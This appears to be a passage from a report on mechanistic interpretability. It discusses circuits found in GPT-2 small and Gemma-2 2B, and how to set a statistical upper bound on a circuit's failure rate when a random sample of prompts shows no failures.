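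In GPT-2 small, the name mover head 9.9 is in the circuits for both groups but receives different signals in each. When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling system describes as the second item in a parallel pair. When the recipient comes first, that signal would point to the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues treat the labels as suggestive, because a language model both wrote and graded them. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that nobody tested whether the circuit from one group works on the other group's prompts.

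Franco and colleagues also traced how Gemma-2 2B names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. To claim that the model finds other state capitals in the same way, a researcher would have to specify which cities and wordings the claim covers, draw new prompts from that set, and test whether the proposed signals cause the answer to each one. The sample should include prompts the model gets wrong. The indirect-object traces cover only prompts it gets right, so they can't explain its mistakes.

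### What zero failures in a sample can establish

Suppose a researcher fixes a circuit, draws $N$ new prompts at random from a template, and finds that the circuit's answer matches the model's on all of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

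$$p = 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

If a circuit has no failures on a sample of 1,000 prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. A higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

The prompts have to be independent of each other and of the search that produced the circuit. Each prompt appears in 1,000 of the million pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested, so the pairs aren't independent. The two researchers suggest counting them as 1,000 trials, which is cautious. Any failure also raises the upper limit on the failure rate, and a single one raises it to about $4.7/N$. Somani's 17-connection quote circuit failed on one of 512 new prompts, so if those prompts were a random sample, its failure rate could be as high as 0.9%.

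The limit applies only to the distribution the prompts were sampled from. Like the max-of-4 bound, it is weaker for a user whose inputs are skewed. If half the sampled prompts name the recipient first, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.6% for someone who writes only such prompts. The limit doesn't cover prompts outside the template. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 0.7% of their standard prompts, but on 23% of prompts with an extra sentence that repeated the recipient's name.

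For a max-of-4 model, random sampling can be compared directly with a proof. If the model answers 1,000 random sequences correctly, its accuracy is at least 99.7% at 95% confidence. This bound is higher than the cubic proof's 95.3% and takes much less work to obtain, but it is not guaranteed. A model with the average accuracy fails on 13,000 sequences and would still pass such a test about 45% of the time. The test also shows that the model is right on only the 1,000 sampled sequences, while the proof shows that it is right on about 16 million.
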